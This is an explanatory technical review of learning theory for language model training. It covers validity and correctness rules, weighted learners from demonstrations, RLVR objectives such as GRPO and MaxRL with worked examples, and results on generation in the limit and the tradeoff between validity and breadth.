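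The number of queries is roughly D/(γε₂), times a logarithmic factor. D is the VC dimension of the possible validity rules, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible combination. γ is a lower bound on the validity rate of the models in the class, and it appears in the bound because rescaling magnifies the classifier's mistakes. If only 10% of a model's output is valid, and the classifier accepts all of it plus invalid outputs that make up another 1%, then one output in eleven is invalid after rescaling. The query bound doesn't depend on |Q| or ε₁, so it can be far lower than the general one.

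### Assuming that the rule for correctness is simple

Joshi and colleagues' main assumption is also that validity follows a simple rule, but their learner has no oracle. It receives questions, each with one correct answer from a demonstrator, and never sees a wrong answer or finds out whether its own answers are correct. It succeeds on a new question if it gives any correct answer. This setup resembles the fine-tuning stage, which *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) classifies as behaviour cloning with log-loss, in which the model learns to copy an expert's distribution.

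Copying works if the demonstrator belongs to a small, known class Π. Joshi and colleagues show that if the demonstrator is always correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a model trained by maximum likelihood on m demonstrations answers wrongly at most a fraction 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/m of the time. This parallels the result about classes that contain the true distribution.

But Π has to describe how particular people write. For mathematics problems, it would have to model which methods certain students prefer and how they word each step. Joshi and colleagues instead propose to model only what makes a solution correct. They assume that the true rule r belongs to a known class R of possible rules, and they let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. They call this the reward-class assumption.

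Many different demonstrators can be compatible with the same rule for which answers are correct. Suppose there are 100 questions with ten correct answers each, and a demonstrator picks at random from its own set of favourite correct answers to each question. There are 1,023 possible sets of favourites for each question, so about 10³⁰¹ possible demonstrators fit this one rule. A small class of demonstrators, however, always yields a small class of rules, because the learner can define one rule per demonstrator that counts any answer it might give as correct. When demonstrations are always correct, the reward-class assumption is therefore weaker than assuming a small class of demonstrators.

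Under the reward-class assumption, copying the demonstrator can be impossible even when answering correctly is easy. If every answer to every question is correct, any learner scores 100% without data. But if there are infinitely many questions, no finite number of demonstrations can determine how the demonstrator would answer the unseen ones. A method that always works under the reward-class assumption must therefore succeed without matching the demonstrator's distribution.

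### How likelihood can be right only once in s tries

Joshi and colleagues give a small example in which maximum likelihood fails even though one answer is always right. There is one question, and there are two possible rules for which answers are acceptable. Rule 1 accepts s answers, including y*. Rule 2 accepts s + 1 answers, and y* is the only one that Rule 1 also accepts. Each rule has one model, which picks uniformly among the answers that the rule accepts. Rule 2 is the true one, and the demonstrator always answers y*.

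After m demonstrations, the likelihood of the first model is (1/s)^m and that of the second is (1/(s + 1))^m. The first is always larger, so maximum likelihood selects the model for the wrong rule. Only one of that model's s answers is correct under the true rule, so it is right 1/s of the time, or 1% when s = 100. More data increases its likelihood relative to the second model's, and with s = 100 the ratio is about 21,000 after 1,000 demonstrations. Answering y* every time would have been correct under either rule.

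A neural network trained on this data would not fail in this way, because it could learn to answer only y*. The failure comes from restricting the models to uniform distributions, none of which matches the demonstrator. Without that restriction, maximum likelihood can still fail in a different way. In another example with two rules, the first accepts only the answer 0 to every question, and the second accepts both 0 and 1. The first rule is true, so every demonstration is 0. If the model class contains every model that obeys either rule, one maximum-likelihood solution answers 0 to the questions in the training data and 1 to all others. When nearly all test questions are new, its accuracy is close to zero.

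This second example shows what likelihood permits rather than what training would produce. A model that answers 0 everywhere has the same likelihood, and a real network would probably generalise that way. Because likelihood does not distinguish between the two models, the success of ordinary fine-tuning on new questions depends on the network and its earlier training.

### Learning by weighting the rules

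The obvious alternative is a majority vote, in which the learner keeps every rule that agrees with the demonstrations so far and gives the answer that most of them accept. The learner can then make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of rules. Joshi and colleagues construct a case in which the true rule accepts only the answer 1, while every other rule accepts 0 on all questions. For each question, only two of these other rules reject 1, so each demonstration eliminates only two rules. The majority vote is always 0, which is wrong.

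Their own learner gives each rule a weight, starting at 1. For each question, it gives the answer for which the accepting rules have the largest total weight. It then sees the demonstration and updates the weights:

- A rule that rejects the demonstration is false, so its weight becomes 0.
- A rule that accepts both the demonstration and the learner's answer keeps its weight.
- A rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer has its weight doubled.

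The table shows one round with four rules. Answer A has a total weight of 3 and answer B has 2, so the learner answers A. The demonstration is B.

| Rule | Answers it accepts | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A and B | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (true) | B | 1 | 2 |

The learner was wrong but cannot detect the error, because rule 3 accepts A and could be the true rule. It still doubles the weight of rule 4 in case A was wrong.

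The total weight never rises, because the rules that accept the learner's answer had at least as much weight as the rules that accept the demonstration. The rules that accept only the learner's answer therefore lose at least as much weight as the rules that accept only the demonstration gain. The true rule always accepts the demonstration, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After k mistakes its weight is 2ᵏ, which cannot exceed the starting total of |R|, so the learner makes at most log₂ |R| mistakes, however many questions it faces. With a million rules, the limit is 19 mistakes, whereas a majority vote can make nearly half a million.

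In the example with s answers, both rules accept y*, but only one rule accepts each of the other answers. The learner answers y* from the start and is never wrong.

To obtain a trained model, the learner goes through m demonstrations once and stores its weights at every step. For each new question, it picks one of the stored steps at random and answers with those weights. If all the demonstrations are correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ its accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most

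(16 log₂ |R| + 12 log₂(2/δ)) / m

For a million rules and 99% confidence, about 41,000 demonstrations reduce the shortfall to 1%. The bound does not depend on how many answers are possible or correct, although both numbers are huge for long solutions.

If the demonstrator sometimes gives poor answers, the learner cannot discard a rule after one disagreement. A softer version of the update therefore reduces the rule's weight instead of setting it to zero. The learner then only has to do as well as the demonstrator, but the number of demonstrations it needs can grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall. A 2007 algorithm by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire also maintains weights over possible rewards, and Joshi and colleagues believe it could be adapted to give the 1/ε² rate. Their own contributions are the faster 1/ε rate for good demonstrators and a method that needs only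 one pass through the data.

### Several responses per question

The slower rate disappears if the learner may give more than one response. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) let the learner return k responses to each question. They compare the best response's score with the demonstrator's score for a single response. For any k of at least 2, the number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε, however bad the demonstrator is.

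Their explanation uses a question with two possible answers, a and b, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer 52% of the time. Because this difference is small, a learner allowed one response needs about 1,700 demonstrations to identify the more common answer 95% of the time. A learner allowed two responses only has to cover the possibilities, so it can return both a and b and needs no demonstrations.

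Additional responses also reduce the effect of the number of rules. Chakraborty and Ma prove that the learner needs at most

(3 log |R| / log k + 3 log(1/δ) + 1) / ε

demonstrations, rounded up. For a million rules, 99% confidence and ε = 1%, this comes to about 7,500 with two responses and 3,000 with sixteen. They prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other learner can do much better in general.

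If several rules plausibly describe what users want, a developer might require one model to match the demonstrator under all of them at once. The 1/ε rate still holds under this stricter requirement, but when ε is small compared with 1/k, a larger k no longer gives the log k improvement.

The learner chooses its k responses one at a time, each time picking the response that satisfies the greatest total weight of rules not satisfied by any earlier response. After seeing the demonstration, it multiplies a rule's weight by 1 + k/4 if only the demonstration satisfied the rule, and by 3/4 if only a learner's response did. No weight reaches zero, so a bad demonstration cannot eliminate the true rule. For graded rewards, the learner replaces each rule with a series of pass marks and applies the same procedure to them.

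The comparison favors the learner, because someone still has to pick the right response. A user who receives both a and b still doesn't know which is right. The gain holds when a program can test the candidates, as with code or formal proofs, but Chakraborty and Ma leave open how much of it would be lost with an imperfect verifier. Their learner also coordinates its k responses so that they differ, whereas developers usually measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, by drawing independent samples from one model. The rates for independent samples are unknown.

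### What real training lacks

The oracle of Hanneke and colleagues correctly classifies any string as valid or invalid. A compiler comes close if the only question is whether a formula compiles, but no program can do the same for a biography. Their algorithm also relies on probabilities of exactly zero. Softmax never produces a zero, so no model that uses it could meet the requirement in step 2, and the filter in step 5 would block nothing. Treating very small probabilities as zero, as top-p sampling does, might work instead, but the proofs do not cover it.

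The theorems about likelihood assume that training finds the model with the lowest loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that exact minimisation is impossible for model classes like neural networks, whose loss surfaces are not convex, and says there are no known studies of how the resulting errors affect performance. Rittler and Chaudhuri's guarantee also requires the model class to contain the true distribution, and they leave using log-loss without that assumption to future work.

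The main obstacle for Joshi and colleagues is computation. The number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, but a direct implementation has to store and update a weight for every rule. A family with ten 32-bit parameters contains 2³²⁰ rules, or about 10⁹⁶. Choosing an answer then requires searching all possible texts for the one with the most weight supporting it. Chakraborty and Ma's learner has the same two problems.

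The need for a finite class of rules is less of an obstacle, because *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) replaces the number of rules with variants of the Littlestone dimension, a measure of complexity that can be finite even for an infinite class. It defines a separate variant for each of three kinds of feedback, in which the learner sees all the correct answers, sees one and learns whether its own answer was wrong, or sees only one. These results establish what a learner could achieve in principle with one response, but they do not reduce the computation needed to search over rules.

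A developer would also have to decide which rules to consider. Pretraining doesn't supply a list of candidate rules for judging answers, and Joshi and colleagues leave open how to derive one from a pretrained model. The nearest practical method is inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a reward function to the demonstrations and trains the model to score well on it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes a version that needs only a fixed set of demonstrations and reports that it keeps the model's answers varied while improving task performance. Joshi and colleagues warn that the true reward cannot be identified from correct answers alone. Their learner doesn't need to identify it because it hedges across all the rules that remain possible, which is also why it requires so much computation.

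## Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a program that can check the model's own attempts at a set of training problems, whereas the learners that Hanneke, Joshi and their colleagues propose need either a perfect oracle or a list of candidate rules for correctness. Developers already use RLVR on a large scale, and recent theory relates it closely to maximum likelihood.

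### One training step

Each step of RLVR has four parts:

1. The training program takes a problem and samples a group of outputs from the current model, often 16 or more.
2. A verifier gives each output a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the output's advantage, which is positive if the output did better than average and negative if it did worse.
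4. The program adjusts the parameters to raise or lower the log-probability of each output in proportion to its advantage.

The verifier scores only the finished output, so every token in it receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces unnecessary steps in a correct solution as strongly as the steps that solved the problem.

If two of the eight outputs in a group are correct, the average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves 0.75 for each correct output and −0.25 for each wrong one. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, which gives advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) introduces MaxRL, which divides by the average reward instead and gives 3 and −1. The table lists the advantage of a correct output first and a wrong output second.

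| Correct outputs out of 8 | Reward minus average | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875, −0.125 | 2.65, −0.38 | 7, −1 |
| 2 | 0.75, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58 | 3, −1 |
| 4 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| 7 | 0.125, −0.875 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.14, −1 |

MaxRL gives the most weight to a rare success, while GRPO gives equal weight to a rare success and to a rare failure on an easy problem. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

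### From Tülu 3 to current practice

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's open account of its training recipe. *Tulu 3* kept the objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a verification function. It credits earlier work that had done this only for mathematics, and it extended the method to instructions that a program can check. Its RLVR stage used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect.

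GRPO doesn't need the second network because it uses the group's average for the same purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 with a mathematics model, DeepSeekMath, and used it again for the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. By August 2025, most RLVR systems used GRPO, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025).

Lambert describes the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 as a small run to improve core skills such as mathematics without harming other skills. He says people now regard it as a precursor of models like R1. Training for leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude had grown to many rounds by 2026, though their developers have not published full details. Tajwar and colleagues call RLVR the dominant way to give language models strong reasoning abilities.

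### Expected reward as an approximation to likelihood

Let p be the probability that the model solves a problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward, which here is the average of p over the training problems. In classification, where a program can compute the probability of the right label directly, developers usually maximize the average of log p. Tajwar and colleagues argue that log p is also the principled objective for other problems with a right answer. They think developers maximize expected reward instead only because nobody can differentiate through the sampling of a long solution.

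The two objectives have a simple relation. The logarithm has the series

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Each power (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a quantity fastest. Then

∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Pass@1 equals p, so the first term is the gradient of the expected reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only this term.

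The omitted terms matter most on hard problems. Since pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the k-th term of the series equals (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p. For a problem that the model solves half the time (p = 0.5), the coefficients of ∇p are 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so the first term is half the total. For a problem with p = 0.01, they are 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + … = 100, so the first term is only a hundredth of the total.

Every method discussed here multiplies ∇p by a weight that depends on p, so the weights show how much each method emphasizes different problems. The GRPO row assumes a large group.

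| Method | Weight | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |
| MaxRL, 16 samples | (1 − (1 − p)¹⁵)/p | 14.0 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| MaxRL, 128 samples | (1 − (1 − p)¹²⁷)/p | 72.1 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| Log-probability of success | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

GRPO's weight is between those of expected reward and likelihood on hard problems, but it rises again on easy ones. A problem that the model solves 99 times in 100 gets the same weight as one it solves once in 100. GRPO's designers did not derive this weighting from an objective; it results from normalizing the rewards by their standard deviation, which they did as a heuristic. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the success probability p, as does the simpler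 method of training on correct samples alone. For large groups, GRPO's function is 2 arcsin √p, the integral of its weight. On any single problem, the updates from all these methods therefore point in the same direction on average, but the methods differ in which problems they weight most heavily.

The gradient ∇p also shrinks as p approaches zero. For a model with a single parameter, the log-odds of success, ∇p = p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 at p = 0.01. Multiplying by the weights gives an update of 0.0099 for expected reward, about 0.1 for GRPO and 0.99 for log p. A model that nearly always fails therefore learns very slowly under expected reward, even when it occasionally succeeds.

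### Estimating the likelihood gradient from samples

MaxRL uses the fact that ∇ log p, where p is the probability that the model's output is correct, equals the average gradient of the log-probability over the model's correct outputs. It estimates this average by sampling N outputs, adding up the gradients for the K correct ones and dividing by K. Ordinary reinforcement learning divides the same sum by N.

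The estimate is zero when no output is correct. At least one output is correct with probability pass@N, so the expected estimate is pass@N times ∇ log p. Substituting the formula for pass@N gives ∇p · (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p, which is the sum of the first N terms of the series. The practical version also subtracts the average gradient over all outputs, which usually reduces noise. It skips this subtraction for groups without a correct output, so it matches only the first N − 1 terms, which is why the exponents in the table are 15 and 127.

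Drawing more samples makes the estimate of the objective less noisy in ordinary reinforcement learning, while in MaxRL it also moves the objective itself closer to log p. Hard problems still need many samples. With p = 0.01 and 16 samples, the chance of even one correct output is 15%, so the extra weight MaxRL gives the problem comes as occasional large updates, separated by many steps in which the problem has no effect.

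### Experiments with MaxRL

Tajwar and colleagues first compared MaxRL with exact maximum likelihood on a task where both are possible, classifying ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. An untrained network picks the right category about 0.1% of the time. After 1,500 steps of training with expected reward, its success rate was still below 0.3%. MaxRL came close to exact maximum likelihood when it drew 1,024 or more samples per image. The network also improved with GRPO, but did worse than with either of those two methods. Expected reward failed partly because the network started from scratch, whereas a pretrained model succeeds often enough to produce usable updates.

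The second task was finding a path through a maze on a 17 by 17 grid. A transformer with 3 million parameters first learned the format from example solutions and then trained on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than the ordinary objective with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. The third task was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A language model with 360 million parameters trained for 50 passes over the same problems.

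The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in many, from runs with 128 samples per problem. The PKPO method maximizes pass@16 directly.

| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| GRPO with a bonus for varied output | 47.2 | 54.0 | 31.1 | 51.6 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
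| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

MaxRL also beats PKPO at pass@16, the quantity that PKPO maximizes, by 92.2 to 76.7 on mazes and 60.3 to 53.6 on GSM8K. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that combining information from many values of k makes better use of the samples, but they have not tested this explanation.

MaxRL's gain over GRPO on GSM8K depends on how long training lasts. GRPO reached its best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes over the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30.

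The largest experiment trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps with 16 samples each. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in single attempts and needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same pass@k. This saving requires a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer. Majority voting, which returns the most common of several thousand answers, is a fairer test for users without a verifier. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 14% on BeyondAIME after MaxRL and 7% after GRPO. On AIME 2025, the scores were 26.7% and 23.3%, a difference of one problem out of thirty.

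These results are stronger evidence for the objective than for any particular recipe for training a frontier model. The experiments left out common additions such as the KL penalty so that only the objectives differed, and 4 billion parameters is small by current standards. The lower diversity reported under GRPO agrees with other studies, although some have found that reinforcement learning can increase pass@k.

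### Whether the likelihood weight is the best one

If weighting hard problems by 1/p works better than weighting all problems equally, an even larger weight might work better still. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies the family of weights 1/p^γ, where γ = 0 gives expected reward, γ = 1 gives likelihood, and larger values favor hard problems even more.

For a single group of eight outputs, every member of the family moves the parameters in the average direction of the correct outputs, and only the length of the step differs. With two correct outputs, the step is multiplied by 0.25 when γ = 0, 1 when γ = 1 and 3 when γ = 2. With one correct output, the multipliers are 0.125, 1 and 4.5. One lucky guess can therefore have a very large effect when γ = 2, and the variance from such guesses grows with the square of the multiplier.

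Zheng concludes that γ = 1 is a natural boundary but not always the best choice. The best value depends on the measure of success, how easily training can change the model's success rate on each problem, and the noise. If training barely changes the success rate on a hard problem, that problem can take up much of an update without improving the test score. The argument is theoretical, and Tajwar and colleagues tested only one alternative from this family, γ = ½. MaxRL matched or beat it on every task, so the open question is mainly about values near or above 1.

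### Likelihood on verified outputs

A framework that Huang and colleagues published in October 2026 arrives at the same objective differently. It describes each training method by the distribution that the model is trained to match, which is the corpus for pretraining and the model's own output distribution, conditioned on success, for RLVR.

Suppose a model gives three correct solutions to a problem probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and gives wrong solutions the remaining 0.90. Its success rate is p = 0.1. Discarding the wrong solutions and rescaling the rest gives the target distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each correct solution is 1/p = 10 times as probable under the target as under the model. The forward KL divergence from the target to the model is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it equals log 10, or −log p. Reducing this divergence raises log p, the objective that MaxRL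 approaches with unlimited samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows the same gradient direction on a single problem but weights problems differently.

RLVR is in a sense maximum likelihood training on a different corpus. The model writes the training text and the verifier removes the failures, so common human mistakes have no influence unless the model reproduces them and the verifier accepts them. Good solutions that the model never writes also have no influence. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same kind of loss and can supply such solutions.

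The corpus also changes as the model improves. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses repeated GRPO updates with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Under mild assumptions, the success probability converges to a fixed value higher than the reference model's.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) treats a reward between 0 and 1 as the probability of a pass, so an output with a reward of 0.7 has a 70% chance of passing. The average pass rate then equals the average reward, so results about imitating successful outputs also apply to graded rewards.

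In the ideal case, learning from verified outputs does not change the relative probabilities of correct solutions. Huang and colleagues consider an update that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the old model to the new one. They prove that it multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same reward by the same factor. If the update raised the success rate in the example from 10% to 50%, the three solutions would have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1.

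Real updates use a limited number of samples, and the resulting noise does change the balance. Suppose a model trains on its own outputs and every output earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. It starts by giving two answers 50% each, and a noisy step shifts the split to 60:40 or 40:60 with equal chance. The average probability of each answer is still 50%, but entropy, the measure of spread defined earlier, falls from 0.69 to 0.67 either way. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, each such step reduces the expected entropy. They show that the same holds if every output earns −1, although one might expect punishing the most common outputs to spread the probability out.

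This drift contributes to the loss of diversity that researchers have observed under RLVR. Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that acts only on changes in the balance among correct outputs, whereas an ordinary KL penalty also resists the shift from wrong answers to correct ones that training is meant to produce. In their tests with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the new penalty preserved about as much variety among correct solutions as an ordinary one and allowed higher accuracy.

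### What rewards can teach that prediction alone does not

Even if RLVR only reweights what a model can already write, it can raise accuracy from chance to perfect. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows this on one task, deciding whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even or odd number of ones. This is extremely hard for neural networks to learn in one step, but easy if the training text goes through the string step by step and keeps a running result.

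In the training data, a share c of the examples include the running results, and the others give only the answer. A model trained on this mixture soon learns to solve the problem with the running results but not without them. Log-loss makes it reproduce the mixture, so it writes a long, correct solution with probability c and otherwise guesses the answer, which is right half the time. For c = 0.25, it is right in 25% + ½ · 75% = 62.5% of samples.

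If a user always takes the most probable next token, the model does no better than chance. Every long solution begins with its first running result, which is the first bit of the string, and a short answer equals that bit half the time. Once the model has written the first bit, the chance that it belongs to a long solution is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.375), or 40%. Stopping is therefore more probable, so the model gives a short answer, which is right half the time. Continuing becomes more probable than stopping when c, the share of long solutions, exceeds one third.

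Reinforcement learning increases the share of long solutions in the mixture. Suppose the training program samples outputs, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. All the long solutions are correct but only half of the guesses are, so the share of long solutions rises from 25% to 40% in one round. This is above the one-third threshold, so the model now works through the whole string when it takes the most probable token each time. The odds of a long solution double in every round, so even if only 1% of the examples were long at the start, the model would pass the threshold in six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove versions of these results for a chain of simple linear predictors.

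Transformers behaved the same way. With strings of 50 bits and c = 0.25, a small model trained on more than ten million examples still performed at chance when it always chose the most probable token. After a short run of reinforcement learning, it was right every time, and its answers had grown from 1 token to 50. With strings of 11 or 12 bits, next-token prediction eventually succeeded without reinforcement learning, so the advantage of reinforcement learning is efficiency, which becomes decisive as problems grow.

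Pretrained models showed a similar pattern. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on a version of GSM8K in which only 5% of the answers included reasoning. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on full reasoning for every problem. Training with GRPO then quickly raised its accuracy to that model's level and beyond. The later solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the model also used what it learned in pretraining.

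### When a weak base model prevents learning

In all these cases, the model could already produce some correct solutions before reinforcement learning started. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained small models to multiply seven-digit numbers, with worked solutions in only 10% of the examples, the models never learned to write worked solutions through next-token prediction, so reinforcement learning had nothing to build on. Starting reinforcement learning too early in pretraining could also fail, even when it made the answers longer.

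A correct intermediate step is useful to RLVR only if it makes the output more likely to pass the verifier. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) model reasoning as a sequence of choices among skills that the base model already has. For each choice, they divide the chance of passing when the model makes it by the chance when it doesn't. On average, training makes a choice more probable when this ratio is above 1 and less probable when it is below 1.

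If the correct choice has a clear advantage at every step, the model learns the whole sequence, and the number of training steps grows only with the square of the sequence's length. That condition is plausible for many mathematics problems, where a mistake makes a correct answer less likely without ruling it out. If the model recovers from a given mistake half the time, avoiding that mistake doubles its chance of passing.

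The even-or-odd task is much harder when the model must discover which hidden subset of the bits counts and has never seen a worked solution. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so choosing correctly whether to include one bit doesn't help unless all the other choices are also correct. For a base model that chooses at random, the ratio exceeds 1 by only 1/2^(d − 1), where d is the number of bits. With 50 bits, this is less than two parts in a quadrillion. Tsilivis and colleagues' version of the task was easy because their experiments included rare worked solutions.

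A weak base model can learn the wrong procedure even from a verifier that works exactly as written. Barzilai and colleagues construct a task with two equally common prompts, in which the model writes two tokens, each a 1 or a 2. The verifier accepts "1 1" after either prompt and "2 2" after only one of them. A model that always writes "1 1" is therefore always accepted, while one that always writes "2 2" is accepted half the time.

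Suppose the base model chooses 1 with probability 0.3 at each position. If its first token is 1, it passes when the second is also 1, which has probability 0.3. If its first token is 2, it passes when the second is also 2 and the prompt allows it, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Training therefore makes 2 more probable. The success rate rises from 33.5% to 50% and stays there, even though the model is moving away from the solution that always passes. If the base model had chosen 1 with probability 0.4, the two chances would have been 0.4 and 0.3, and training would have raised the success rate to 100%. The threshold for the probability of choosing 1 is one third, as in the even-or-odd experiments, but for a different reason.

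## Validity and breadth

A model can reach a success rate of 100% on a problem by giving the same correct answer every time. Breadth, or how much of the valid set a model can produce, is therefore a separate goal. Researchers call a severe loss of breadth mode collapse. Theorists have studied whether a generator that learns from examples must give up breadth to avoid errors. Experimenters have studied whether RLVR, which makes correct answers more frequent, also makes them less varied.

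### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between a generator and an adversary. Both start with the same list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …, each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly chooses the true language K from this list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each string, the generator must output a string that the adversary has not yet shown, and it never finds out whether its outputs belong to K. The generator generates in the limit if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs are new strings from K.

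In an older and harder version of the game, the learner has to name K. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that this is impossible even for some simple collections of languages, and Dana Angluin later characterised the collections for which it is possible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable collection, meaning any collection that can be put in a list, even an infinite one.

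A simple family of languages shows how their algorithm works. Let L₁ contain all the positive integers. For each n ≥ 2, let Lₙ contain the numbers from 1 to n and the powers of two, so that L₅ consists of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 16, 32 and so on. If the adversary has shown the numbers from 1 to 5, K could be L₁, L₅ or any later language. Answering 7 would be correct if K were L₁ but wrong if K were L₅, whereas 8 belongs to every language still possible.

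At step t, the algorithm does the following:

1. Take the first t languages in the list and discard any that lack a string the adversary has shown.
2. Among the rest, find the critical languages. A language is critical if it lies entirely inside every remaining language that comes before it in the list.
3. Choose the critical language that comes last in the list, and output its smallest member that the adversary has not shown.

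The table follows the algorithm when K is L₁ and the adversary simply counts upwards.

| Step | Shown so far | Critical languages | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | L₁ | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | L₁, L₂ | 4 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | L₁, L₃ | 4 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | L₁, L₅ | 8 |
| 9 | 1 to 9 | L₁, L₉ | 16 |

The outputs eventually become valid whichever language K is the true one. If a language before K in the list lacks some string of K, the algorithm discards it once the adversary shows that string. After finitely many steps, every remaining language before K contains all of K, so K is critical and stays critical. Any critical language after K must be a subset of K. Therefore, once t is also large enough for the algorithm to consider K, the algorithm chooses K or a subset of K.

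The generator cannot detect when it has reached this stage, so it keeps moving to later and smaller languages. In the example, every positive integer is valid, but the generator outputs only powers of two. It produces just 19 of the first million integers, however long the game lasts. In the early steps, the generator may still choose a language that is too large, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to hallucination. They compare the later narrowing to mode collapse. They left open whether a valid generator could avoid the narrowing.

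### When validity and full breadth conflict

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) answers this question for training strings drawn at random from a distribution that gives every string in K a positive probability. A generator is consistent if the probability that all its possible outputs are unseen strings from K approaches 1 as the training data grows. It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen string in K approaches 1. Breadth keeps the forward KL divergence finite, and consistency keeps the reverse KL divergence finite.

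If no algorithm can identify K from examples, no language model can have both consistency and breadth. This theorem applies to every generator for which a program can determine whether it could ever produce a given string, including all generators that write one token at a time. For collections in which an algorithm can identify K, a model can have both.

The family of integers shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose a generator eventually matched the unseen part of whichever language was true. The adversary first lists powers of two, which make up L₂, until the generator can produce exactly the unseen ones. This must happen eventually, since L₂ may be the true language. The adversary then reveals 3 and lists elements of L₃ until the generator matches that language, then does the same with L₄, and so on. Over the whole game it lists every positive integer, so the true language is L₁.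 But infinitely often, the set the generator can produce leaves out nearly all of L₁.

Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of strings does not help, at least for generators that eventually stop changing. Examples of invalid strings are useful because they rule out candidate languages. In the integer family, learning that 6 is invalid rules out L₁ and every language from L₆ onwards. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, given both valid and invalid examples, a generator can achieve both consistency and full breadth for every countable collection of languages. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could therefore reduce hallucination while limiting mode collapse.

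### Breadth as a density

Full breadth is a demanding standard, and Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, instead measure how much breadth a generator achieves. They put the strings of K in a fixed order and compute what share of the first N strings the generator ever outputs. This share may never settle as N grows, so they use the lower density, roughly the lowest level to which the share keeps returning. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has a density of zero in the integer example.

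No generator can guarantee a density above 1/2, even if it knows K from the start, because the adversary can always reveal the first string in the order that neither side has produced. Kleinberg and Wei first guaranteed a density of 1/8 for every countable collection. A few months later, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2. It also showed that if the adversary reveals only part of K, with density α, the generator can still reach a density of α/2.

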